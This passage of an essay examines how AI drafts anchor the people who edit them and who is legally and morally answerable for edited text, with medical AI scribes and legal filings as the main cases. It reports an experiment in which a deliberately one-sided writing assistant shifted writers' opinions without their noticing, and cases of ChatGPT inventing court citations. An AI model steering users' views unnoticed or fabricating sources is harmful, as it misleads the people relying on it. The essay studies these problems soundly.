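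A better way to isolate that pull is to give similar editors different drafts. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had GPT-5 translate an English editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied vocabulary and natural French structures. They randomly assigned 12 Master's students to edit one version or the other. The richer draft had 5.6% more lexical variety before editing, and the texts made from it had 5.5% more afterwards. Differences in sentence structure, by contrast, were no longer significant after editing. The students seem to have rebuilt awkward sentences while leaving the choice of words largely to the model. (Those with the more fluent draft also missed more of its errors.)

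None of the students in the experiment translated from scratch, and professionals may be less influenced by the drafts they edit. Even so, random assignment makes it unlikely that the source text or the editors' habits explain the difference in vocabulary.

Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, found that AI translations of literature into Dutch were lexically rich, but that translations by different models were harder to tell apart from each other than from human ones. They note that a single AI text can look more varied than a single human text even when AI texts as a whole are more alike. No human edited those translations, but if editors keep the model's vocabulary, as the French students did, their texts are likely to converge in the same way. The usual measures of post-editese would miss this because they measure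 variety within a text.

### Writers' opinions

A draft's influence may matter little if it only changes the word choice in an insurance document, but it matters more if it also changes the opinion a person puts her name to. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing about whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused, an assistant instructed to take one side suggested how to continue. The paper reviews earlier experiments, which found that such assistants shift both what people write and the opinions they hold afterwards.

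The researchers studied how this happens by replaying the writing sessions of 19 people to them and analysing logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had finished thinking of their own points, so the writers spent their effort judging the assistant's ideas and building on those they accepted. Writers who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to cover it in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers did not notice this influence and felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

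That assistant was deliberately biased and interrupted people mid-thought, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished draft. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested something closer to ordinary editing. They asked 1,501 British adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

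Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it reflected their opinion better. But readers who did not know about the AI judged the writers to be more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points) from these paragraphs than from the ones the writers wrote themselves. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them sound more extreme. In a follow-up, writers who were explicitly warned that this could happen did not edit more.

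Röttger and colleagues measured how opinions come across, not whether the writers changed their minds. They also treat the writer's own paragraph as the standard, though someone who writes poorly may sound less sure than she is. The AI added 18.3 points of apparent confidence for writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident and 2.6 for those whose paragraphs seemed among the most confident, so it may partly have been correcting for poor writing. The participants also had little at stake, and a politician would presumably edit a speech more carefully. Still, the participants had just written down their opinions, and most of them approved a text that gave strangers a different impression of those opinions.

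### Writing first

One proposed remedy for anchoring is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. Yale's medical school did this with first-year students. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) reports that all 104 students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note on their own, and 47 of them volunteered to read an AI scribe's note on the same visit and submit a revised version of theirs. Trained raters scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

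Scores barely changed on nine of the ten elements. On the tenth, the chief complaint (the short statement of why the patient came), fully acceptable entries fell from 21 to 16 and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven. To get full marks, students had to say how long the symptom had lasted, and only eight of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Some students apparently copied the AI scribe's brief wording and left out the duration too. The result is borderline (P = .05) and could be chance, since ten elements were tested, but anchoring would produce this kind of error.

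Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected the students' reasoning. The trial can't establish this, because no group started from the AI note. It also measured quality, not resemblance, so a student could have adopted much of the scribe's wording without any change in score.

Writing first can't be enough, because the Boston oncologists and Röttger's writers also produced their own versions before they saw the AI's. The difference is that the Yale students revised their own text with the AI's beside it, while the others edited the AI's. Röttger and colleagues found some evidence that the starting text matters. When the AI worked only from a numerical rating, its paragraphs shifted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales, compared with 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's own paragraph. But this protection requires somebody to write the whole text first,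 which is the work that an AI draft is supposed to save.

### The editor's own judgment

A doctor who considers a draft's suggestion and agrees with it has used her judgment, as she would if a colleague had persuaded her. The conclusion is still hers even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. But the final text would look the same if she had merely found nothing to object to. We can't tell which happened from her sense of control, since the writers in Bhat's study felt in control while the assistant was steering them.

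It is therefore reasonable to call the final text a judgment the editor was willing to accept, but not to assume she would have reached it alone. This matters when people rely on several reviewers. Suppose a patient asks two doctors whether a new symptom can wait, and both edit drafts from the same model. Their replies may well agree, but the second is not necessarily an independent opinion.

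## Who is legally answerable for an edited text?

Regulators and courts mostly look at who signed or published a text and whether that person took reasonable care over it. It seldom matters legally whether a doctor, for example, would have written a note herself. Professions differ in how much checking they expect and in how readily someone other than the signer is held responsible.

### What a signature commits a doctor to

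Medicare, the US federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, can refuse to pay for care if nobody has signed the record. CMS (2022), the agency that runs it, stated that a clinician's handwritten mark on a document "signifies knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation." Because of the "or", a doctor who signs a note without reading it still takes on an obligation. In a July 2025 document, CMS clarified that clinicians must also sign records transcribed by AI, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*.

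Guidance from professional regulators is similar to these billing rules. Ahpra, the agency that registers Australian health practitioners, holds anyone who uses an AI scribe responsible for checking that its records are accurate and relevant. Its guidance, *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* (last reviewed in August 2024), applies existing codes of conduct and creates no new duty. In its *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care more specifically tells clinicians to correct errors before saving a record, ideally during the visit or as it ends, and to label the record as made with AI.

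The current statement in England is NHS England's letter of 29 July 2026 to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It says users remain responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" whatever an AI scribe generates before anyone relies on it for a patient's care.

American doctors answer to state medical boards, which can discipline them or take away their licences. The boards' national federation, the FSMB, set out its position on AI in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). TechTarget quotes it as saying that physicians who choose to use AI "accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations." TMLT, a Texas malpractice insurer, reads the federation's guidance more broadly. Its *Using AI medical scribes* tells doctors that they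 remain fully responsible for everything in the record, however it was produced.

According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) wanted physicians to be "solely liable" for harm. Courts decide who pays compensation, though a patient's lawyer could cite the federation's position. That position may change, since the federation set up a group in May 2026 to draft new recommendations or model guidelines (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

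Under all this guidance, doctors must review drafts but need not change them. A doctor who carefully reads a correct draft and signs it unchanged has met her duty.

### When a missed error becomes malpractice

A regulator can discipline a doctor for careless records even if no patient comes to harm. But to win compensation for negligence, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the harm. A wrong dose in a note may cause no harm, for instance if the doctor entered the prescription separately and got it right.

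Few courts have applied these tests to AI drafts. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, calls liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted" and notes that case law is limited. Courts will probably find it hardest to decide what counts as reasonable checking.

Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English courts have traditionally accepted a doctor's conduct if a responsible body of medical opinion would support it. A doctor who missed an error could point to Biro's simulation, where most physicians did the same, and argue that an ordinary competent doctor would have missed it too. But since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), judges can reject a professional practice that doesn't stand up to logical analysis. A doctor who signed notes unread would struggle to defend that practice,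 because the health service tells every user to review them. The argument is more likely to succeed for a doctor who read the note but missed something subtle, such as a symptom the scribe had left out.

The patient's case is simpler if the doctor added the error herself, because the complaint is about what she wrote instead of what she failed to notice. The patient still has to prove carelessness, but in practice a doctor would struggle to justify typing the wrong dose.

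### Translators and their clients

Most countries have no board that licenses and disciplines translators, so the contract usually decides who answers for a post-edited text. The post-editing standard, ISO 18587, is voluntary, but a client can write it into the contract. The post-editor must then check the machine's output against the source and make sure the translation adds and omits nothing. The standard also requires post-editors to have a translation degree, another degree plus two years of professional experience, or five years of experience.

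ISO 17100, the corresponding standard for ordinary translation, requires a second person to compare the translation with the source. ISO 18587 doesn't require this check, so the post-editor may be the only person who reads both texts.

If the translation is wrong, the client will normally claim against the agency it hired, and the agency may then try to recover the money from the freelancer who post-edited it. Liability depends largely on what the client ordered. Under a contract for light post-editing, a safety instruction with its meaning reversed is almost certainly a breach, but a clumsy sentence is not. The freelancer also needs to know whether her professional indemnity insurance covers machine-translated work. Ahpra advises health practitioners to check the same thing about AI tools.

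### Lawyers and unchecked filings

Courts have been quicker to punish lawyers than doctors, partly because a judge can see the error in the filing and doesn't need to wait for anyone to be harmed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that she has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that, to the best of her resulting knowledge, its legal arguments have a proper basis.

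In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing without checking the cases it cited. Several did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also based the sanction on the lawyers' decision to stand by the cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them.

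*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama case, is closer to that of an editor who introduces an error. A lawyer revising a colleague's draft added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. The judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the filings, and removed all three from the case. A member of a legal team can therefore be held responsible for an edit that someone else made.

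English judges take the same view of material that comes from outside the firm. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator because he could not transfer his duty to check the research to a client.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) gives lawyers more discretion, letting the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize many contracts, for example, may not have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller sample and found it accurate. NHS England and the Australian commission make no such allowance for scribes, however accurate they have been. The stricter rule suits clinical notes better, because a scribe that is accurate on average can still get a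 particular patient's dose wrong.

### Publishers and the EU's labelling rule

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations and professionals to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

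Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, a publisher can't satisfy this rule by having someone glance at each article. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examines the substance of the text, and it must include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has, and in practice uses, the authority to approve, change or reject the text because of its substance. Correcting spelling or grammar isn't enough, and neither is having an editorial policy or using a second AI system to check the first.

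In the examples, an AI-generated safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it before release. An AI-supported translation of a person's article also needs no label once someone has reviewed it, so a conscientious post-editor can relieve the publisher of the duty to label. But articles that one AI writes and another edits need a label if a human checks only the grammar. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to change the substance after approval, so an editor who approves an article and then has a chatbot rewrite it would need to review it again or label it.

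The amount of editing therefore doesn't affect whether the publisher must disclose. An expert who checks every fact has reviewed the text even if she changes nothing, but moving 200 commas doesn't count as review. Lee's doctor, who signs in five seconds, would fail this test. Article 50(4) doesn't cover her notes, because a text that only a closed group can read is not published. Still, the EU now defines the review of an article about a drug in more detail than most medical guidance defines the review of a patient's prescription.

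Editorial responsibility, the exception's other condition, means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. It can belong to an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find, which gives readers somebody to complain to. National law still determines whether the publisher owes compensation to a reader who acted on a false statement.

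These guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 50(4) differently. When the European Commission (2026) approved the text in July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists most of the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. Breaches of Article 50(4) can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

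A voluntary code of practice gives publishers one way to show that they comply. Signatories without established editorial procedures must write down who is responsible and how they organise review, but they don't have to document the review of each text. An authority investigating a dubious article may therefore find a written policy but no proof that anyone followed it for that article.

### The hospital, the firm and the agency

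A harmed patient will often claim against the hospital, regardless of what the doctor signed, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. In England, a patient normally sues the NHS trust (the body that runs the hospital), and a state-backed scheme covers the claim, so a salaried doctor rarely pays compensation herself. In the United States, more depends on the contract, because many doctors who work in hospitals are not hospital employees.

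NHS England's guidance adds that a trust may have a "non-delegable duty" of care to the patient, which it keeps even when it hires a supplier to provide the scribe. If nobody can establish who else was liable, or if the supplier lacks the insurance to pay, liability may default to the trust, which can then pursue the supplier.

A hospital can also be at fault in its own right. In its July letter, NHS England tells boards to make sure their organisations train staff, consider the risk of automation bias, and have contracts that let them monitor a scribe's performance, particularly when the underlying model changes. A patient would have an easier claim against a trust that ignored all this. In Australia, the Victorian Department of Health's *Ambient AI scribes* (2026) sets a minimum standard for public health services that use scribes.

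Workload gets much less attention. The July letter does not mention giving doctors enough time to review. A notice from a New South Wales health body, HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, does advise practitioners that they may need to adjust their workflows so that they can check and correct notes, but it leaves the arrangements to them. If a hospital booked patients so tightly that nobody could read the notes, a patient could argue that the schedule itself was negligent. She would still need evidence that more time would have prevented the error, and the hospital would reply that the doctor had signed. (Whether it is fair to blame the doctor in those circumstances is a separate matter.)

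Doctors who bring in their own software are more exposed to liability. In June 2025 NHS England warned that any organisation or clinician using a scribe that did not meet its standards would be liable for it, as SSLMCs reported. NHS England has since relaxed one of those standards, on medical device registration, but a doctor who uses an unapproved app still gives her employer less reason to support her.

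Lawyers' employers face more explicit rules. Under Rule 11, a US court must hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. In the *Al-Haroun* judgment, the High Court said that managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical measures to ensure lawyers check AI output. It said it would ask at future hearings whether they had taken those measures.

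### What the vendor's terms can and can't do

EverHealth's *Reviewing and Editing the Note*, a help page for an AI scribe, tells doctors, "You own the note and the codes." It describes the scribe's output as a draft and the doctor's review as "the same standard you apply to any documentation." The page isn't a contract, but it reflects how vendors generally divide responsibility. Castro (2026), a physician, writes in the opinion piece *AI in clinical documentation* that most vendors' contracts assign ownership of the output to the user.

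Copyright ownership has little to do with liability. A doctor could own the copyright in a note without owing anyone compensation, or owe compensation for a note that has no copyright owner. The contract matters more, because it may limit the vendor's liability or require the hospital to reimburse the vendor for claims. Many users may not know whether their contract does either, since only 66% of general practitioners in a survey cited by O'Kane and colleagues had read the terms and conditions.

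The hospital and the vendor can agree by contract how to share a loss, but their contract ordinarily can't take away the patient's right to sue the vendor, because she never agreed to it.

Regulation could put more of the burden on vendors, but in Britain the promise of human review helps keep AI scribes outside the rules on medical devices. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), gives five examples of products that are not medical devices, including a scribe that summarises a visit. In all five, a clinician reviews the output. The same software would become a medical device if the scribe's vendor advertised that it "guides diagnosis". An agent that saves transcripts without review and orders tests on its own would also be a medical device, though the guidance doesn't make clear whether skipping the review would be enough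 by itself.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that before the guidance, NHS England required suppliers to register their scribes as low-risk medical devices before it would list them. Critics quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* argue that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Suppliers to the NHS must still meet a clinical safety standard, but the makers of unregulated scribes are exempt from the legal duty to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, and the doctor's review is meant to make up for that.

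### When product liability reaches the vendor

The patient can also bring a claim under product liability law. In the EU, the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people it injures, even if it was not careless. The original 1985 directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them online. It covers products that reach the market after that date. If a vendor's update substantially modifies an older scribe, the new rules may cover that scribe too.

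The patient has to prove that the scribe was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier by letting a court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

Three of the directive's provisions bear on edited drafts. A warning to check the output does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. That liability does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor who missed the error, contributed to the harm, though the vendor may still try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

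The vendor's best defence is probably that the scribe worked as intended. It would argue that everybody knows scribes make mistakes, which is why vendors sell their output as a draft, and that a draft with an occasional error is no more defective than a trainee's. The patient could reply that the directive judges safety partly by how people can be expected to use a product, and that after Biro's experiment a vendor can hardly claim to be surprised that doctors miss errors. This reply seems stronger for a scribe that regularly confuses doses than for one that makes a rare slip, but no court has yet ruled on that distinction under the new directive.

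A vendor might also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper a defective product. A patient would answer that she is complaining about the software that produced the note, not the note itself. That distinction seems right, since the newspaper only printed someone's advice, while the scribe generated the wrong dose.

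The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In Australia, the laws that can apply to AI scribes include medical negligence and consumer law on product safety, according to slides by the health-law researcher Megan Prictor.

### One wrong dose, three histories

A doctor tells a patient with arthritis to take 10 mg of methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, once a week. The signed note lists the dose as once a day. A second doctor prescribes from the note, and the patient takes the drug daily and becomes dangerously ill. The three versions of this case below differ only in how the signed note was produced.

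| How the error got there | The doctor who signed | The scribe's vendor, under the new EU directive | What the edits show |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The scribe wrote "daily"; the doctor edited other lines | Probably negligent for missing it | Possibly liable | She worked on the note but left the dose |
| (b) The scribe wrote "weekly"; the doctor changed it to "daily" | Probably negligent for writing it | Probably not liable | She made the error herself |
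| (c) The scribe wrote "daily"; the doctor approved the note unedited | Probably negligent for missing it | Possibly liable | Nothing about whether she read it |

The doctor faces liability in all three versions, because she signed the note and a careful reviewer would check the dose of a dangerous drug. EverHealth's own help page lists medications and doses first among the things to double-check. Her employer would normally answer for her negligence in each version. The second doctor and the pharmacist may share the liability, because daily methotrexate for arthritis is a well-known and sometimes fatal mistake.

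For her, (a) differs from (c) mainly in the evidence. In (a), her edits prove that she opened the note and read at least some of it. This might help her before a medical board, which may treat an honest oversight more leniently than signing notes unread. It helps less against a claim for compensation, because her edits to the family history don't excuse carelessness about the dose. It could even hurt her, because if she corrected the spelling of "methotrexate" and left "daily" beside it, she can hardly say that she never saw the line.

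In (c), a log showing that she signed after five seconds would count against her. If it showed five minutes, it would support her account, but the dose would still be wrong.

Version (b) changes the outcome as well as the evidence, but mostly for the vendor. The scribe's draft was correct, so no defect in it caused the harm. The patient's claim against the vendor would probably fail, though it might still succeed if the doctor didn't type the change herself. EverHealth's users can tell the scribe in plain language what to change. If she asked it to make the patient's folic acid daily and it changed the methotrexate too, the software would again have made the error, and her mistake would be failing to check the revision.

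The vendor's liability therefore depends on a fact that the signed note can't establish. If the hospital kept only the final text, (b) looks exactly like (a) and (c). The patient might then sue a vendor whose scribe got the dose right, or never learn that she had a claim against a vendor whose scribe got it wrong.

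## Does the signer have enough control to deserve the blame?

A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent compares her with a reasonable doctor, so it may find her liable without asking whether she had a fair chance of catching the error that day. But whether she deserves blame depends heavily on that chance. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she knew or could have found out what she was doing, and could have done otherwise.

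Suppose a doctor signs a note after five seconds, and the note says "daily" where she told the patient "weekly". She didn't know about the error. If she had time to read the note but spent it on her phone, she could have found out, and she meets both conditions. If the next patient was already in the room, she could still have left the note unsigned until the evening, but doing that with every note would take an hour of her time at home. People generally deserve less blame as the alternative becomes more burdensome. The case against her therefore depends partly on how long proper review takes and whether she has to do it in her own time.

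### The time budget

Take a doctor who signs 20 notes a day, each with 500 words drafted by the scribe. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, she needs

20 × 500 ÷ 240 ≈ 42 minutes a day

or about two minutes a note. This allows for one reading, with no corrections and no checks against the patient's chart. The assumed length may be low. Yazdany's slides put the average progress note at 5,961 characters, which is probably more than 900 words, though some of that may be material the scribe didn't write.

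*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much time scribes save. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic health systems. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

The 16 minutes are what the scribe saved after whatever reading and editing the clinicians already did, so comparing them with 42 minutes of careful review doesn't show that review takes more than twice the time the scribe saves. The clinicians still spent about 2.6 hours on documentation per eight scheduled patient hours, and 42 minutes of reading would fit within that. Those eight hours are also not necessarily one working day. These clinicians averaged fewer than 30 visits a week, so a doctor with 20 notes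 a day is much busier than most of them.

The comparison does support a narrower claim. If the busy doctor saves 16 minutes a day but reads only 60% of what the scribe drafts, reading the rest would take about 17 minutes and cancel the saving. She would have more room if she saved as much as the clinicians who used a scribe for at least half their visits, whose documentation time fell by 27 minutes. (Most of the clinicians had volunteered for the scribe, so others might save less.)

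There is little sign that hospitals have filled the saved time with more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found about half an extra visit a week, and none of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

Measurements suggest that clinicians typically spend much longer than five seconds on a note. Lee offered that figure as an illustration and gave no data for it. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 93 seconds between the first and last edit to a note at the Swedish operations of a private healthcare provider. This excludes any reading before the first edit but includes interruptions. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe spent a median of 7.0 minutes in notes per appointment, compared with 7.5 before.

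We can learn little from these medians about the doctors who hurry. More than a third of the 376,596 notes in the Swedish data had no recorded edit. Sanmark and colleagues, some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, could not tell whether clinicians had accepted those notes, edited them in another program or discarded them. Blame also concerns one doctor and one note, so we can't use even a reassuring median to judge how much control a doctor had when the clinic was running an hour late.

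### The responsibility gap

If the doctor had no fair chance of catching the error, the vendor may not be to blame either. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, sometimes nobody is. Normally the operator answers for what a machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for what it does when it doesn't. This is fair because each can predict the part they answer for. But a learning machine learns its behaviour from experience, and even its makers can't read what a neural network has learned.

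Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimize overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted that wait. He concludes that blaming anyone for such an outcome would be unjust, and that society must either give up these machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

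Matthias doubted that human reviewers could close the gap. Discussing software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, he called it a "trivial solution" to have an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected this because the software was meant for places without experts, and because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert. More generally, he argued that expert supervision is increasingly impossible, because it costs too much or because the machine has more information or works too fast. These objections are weaker for scribes, because the doctor is already there, heard the conversation herself, and can read the draft at her own pace. A scribe can save her typing even if she checks every word, so the objection about cost would apply only if checking took as long as writing.

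A better reply to Matthias is that people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they could not predict the particular harm. We blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though he could not know which child would step into the road. A scribe's vendor can't foresee that "weekly" will become "daily" in one patient's note, but it knows that scribes sometimes get doses wrong. The hospital that buys the scribe also knows this, and it can decide how much time to allow for checking.

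Matthias partly anticipates this. He accepts that the lift company might be responsible for selling its product without proper warnings, but he dismisses statistical predictions because they can't rule out a specific error. Blame, however, requires only that someone took an unreasonable risk, and for many scribe errors somebody probably did. If the vendor, the hospital and the doctor all took reasonable care and an error still got through, nobody deserves blame, as with ordinary accidents.

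### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed, not that no one will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, and managers had let a problem with clogged filters continue for weeks. Early news reports blamed human error.

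On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

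Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she argues that they took much more of the blame than their share of the control justified. This didn't happen in another of her cases, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and the public learned of the accidents only after investigators had traced them to the software. Elish thinks people are more likely to blame an operator soon after a widely reported accident, if the operator could see that something was wrong but was badly placed to fix it.

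Some clinicians describe their own position in similar terms. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, Atiku and Olakotan (2026) analysed 484 comments from Reddit forums used mainly by clinicians and concluded that the signature works as a "legal shock absorber" for institutions. One commenter complained that any workplace that puts productivity first discourages proofreading. Another leaves most of the AI scribe's assessments and plans unchanged. The researchers chose threads for variety, so the comments can't show how common these views or habits are.

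One obvious objection is that a doctor with a draft has far more control than those pilots did. The Air France crew had less than five minutes, with alarms sounding and a stall warning that came back whenever they did the right thing. The doctor knows what she prescribed, the draft is in plain language, and she can usually put off signing. She may be the only person who could catch a wrong dose just by reading. Doctors would also have less reason to check drafts if nobody blamed them for signing without reading.

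This objection seems right when the error is visible and the doctor has two minutes to spare. It is weaker when the error is an omission, or when automation bias has set in by the twentieth note of the day. Elish cites research showing a similar decline in pilots' awareness as automation increases. A hospital can plan for automation bias more easily than a doctor can overcome it by trying harder.

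### Meaningful human control

If a signature alone doesn't establish control, we need an account of what does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed one for autonomous weapons and meant it to apply more widely. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control, for instance if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

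Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. An image classifier failed at this when it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The same test works for a doctor and a scribe taken together. If the doctor would have signed even with a wrong dose in the draft, her review gives her no control over the dose, even when the draft is correct.

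Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This allows us to blame people for earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but we blame him for choosing to drink. Likewise, a doctor who rushes her notes because she took on extra paid sessions may be to blame for taking them on. If her employer filled the afternoon without asking her, the blame falls on whoever made the timetable.

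The conditions also create a duty for vendors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it unduly hard for users to check a system. A vendor could meet this duty by linking each sentence of a draft to the part of the conversation it came from. The scribe in Sanmark's study enforces a review period before a clinician can transfer a note to the record, which gives the clinician time to read the note but doesn't ensure that they do.

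Two groups can still leave a gap in responsibility between them. In their military example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Scribes could easily create the same gap. The vendor knows how often its drafts are wrong and relies on doctors to correct them. Doctors know they are responsible but may trust the drafts too much, as most of the physicians in Biro's simulation did.

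The tracing condition is too easy to satisfy, because one suitable person anywhere in the chain is enough. A hospital executive who understood the scribe's limits and expected criticism for its errors could meet it even if every doctor had ten seconds per note. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons the system should track, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. If the hospital mainly wants notes that support its bills, a scribe could track that aim very well. The two conditions can therefore help show whether anyone controlled the process, but they can't establish that the signer did.

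### One line corrected, the next line missed

Suppose the doctor corrects "left knee" to "right knee" in a draft but overlooks a painkiller dose on a neighbouring line that is ten times too high. People could draw opposite conclusions from her edit.

She is certainly responsible for "right knee", which she wrote. For the dose, as in the methotrexate case, her edit is only evidence that she had a chance to notice the error, though some would say it makes her more responsible for the whole note because it proves that she read and shaped the text.

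But correcting the knee error didn't give her any more control over the dose. If a colleague with the same schedule signed the same draft unread and missed both errors, it would be strange to blame the doctor who caught one more than the colleague who caught neither. It would also be unwise, since doctors who expected this would learn to leave drafts alone. And if the second error were an omission, such as a missing allergy, correcting the knee error would show almost nothing about whether she could have noticed it.

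Others would worry that the doctor's edit lets the vendor and the hospital off too lightly. This fear is reasonable when it comes to compensation, because the sum is fixed and the vendor doesn't have to pay whatever the doctor's side pays. The vendor therefore has a motive to present her edits as proof that she took charge of the text. Malpractice law in the United States already places liability for negligence mainly on physicians and leaves vendors with limited exposure, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026).

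Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, however. If the hospital allowed 20 seconds per note, it decided that before she opened the draft, and her correction doesn't make the decision any better. A vendor that knowingly sold a scribe that often confused doses is just as much at fault whether or not she corrected the knee error. Her edit should reduce the vendor's blame only if it changed something relevant to the harm, for example if she typed the wrong dose herself or deleted a mark the scribe had added to show that the dose was uncertain.

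### How observers assign blame and credit

Ordinary people, including jurors, may not reason this way. Researchers have tested how people judge doctors who use AI, but in most of these experiments the doctor accepts, rejects or overlooks the AI's advice. None of the medical experiments below involves a doctor editing a draft.

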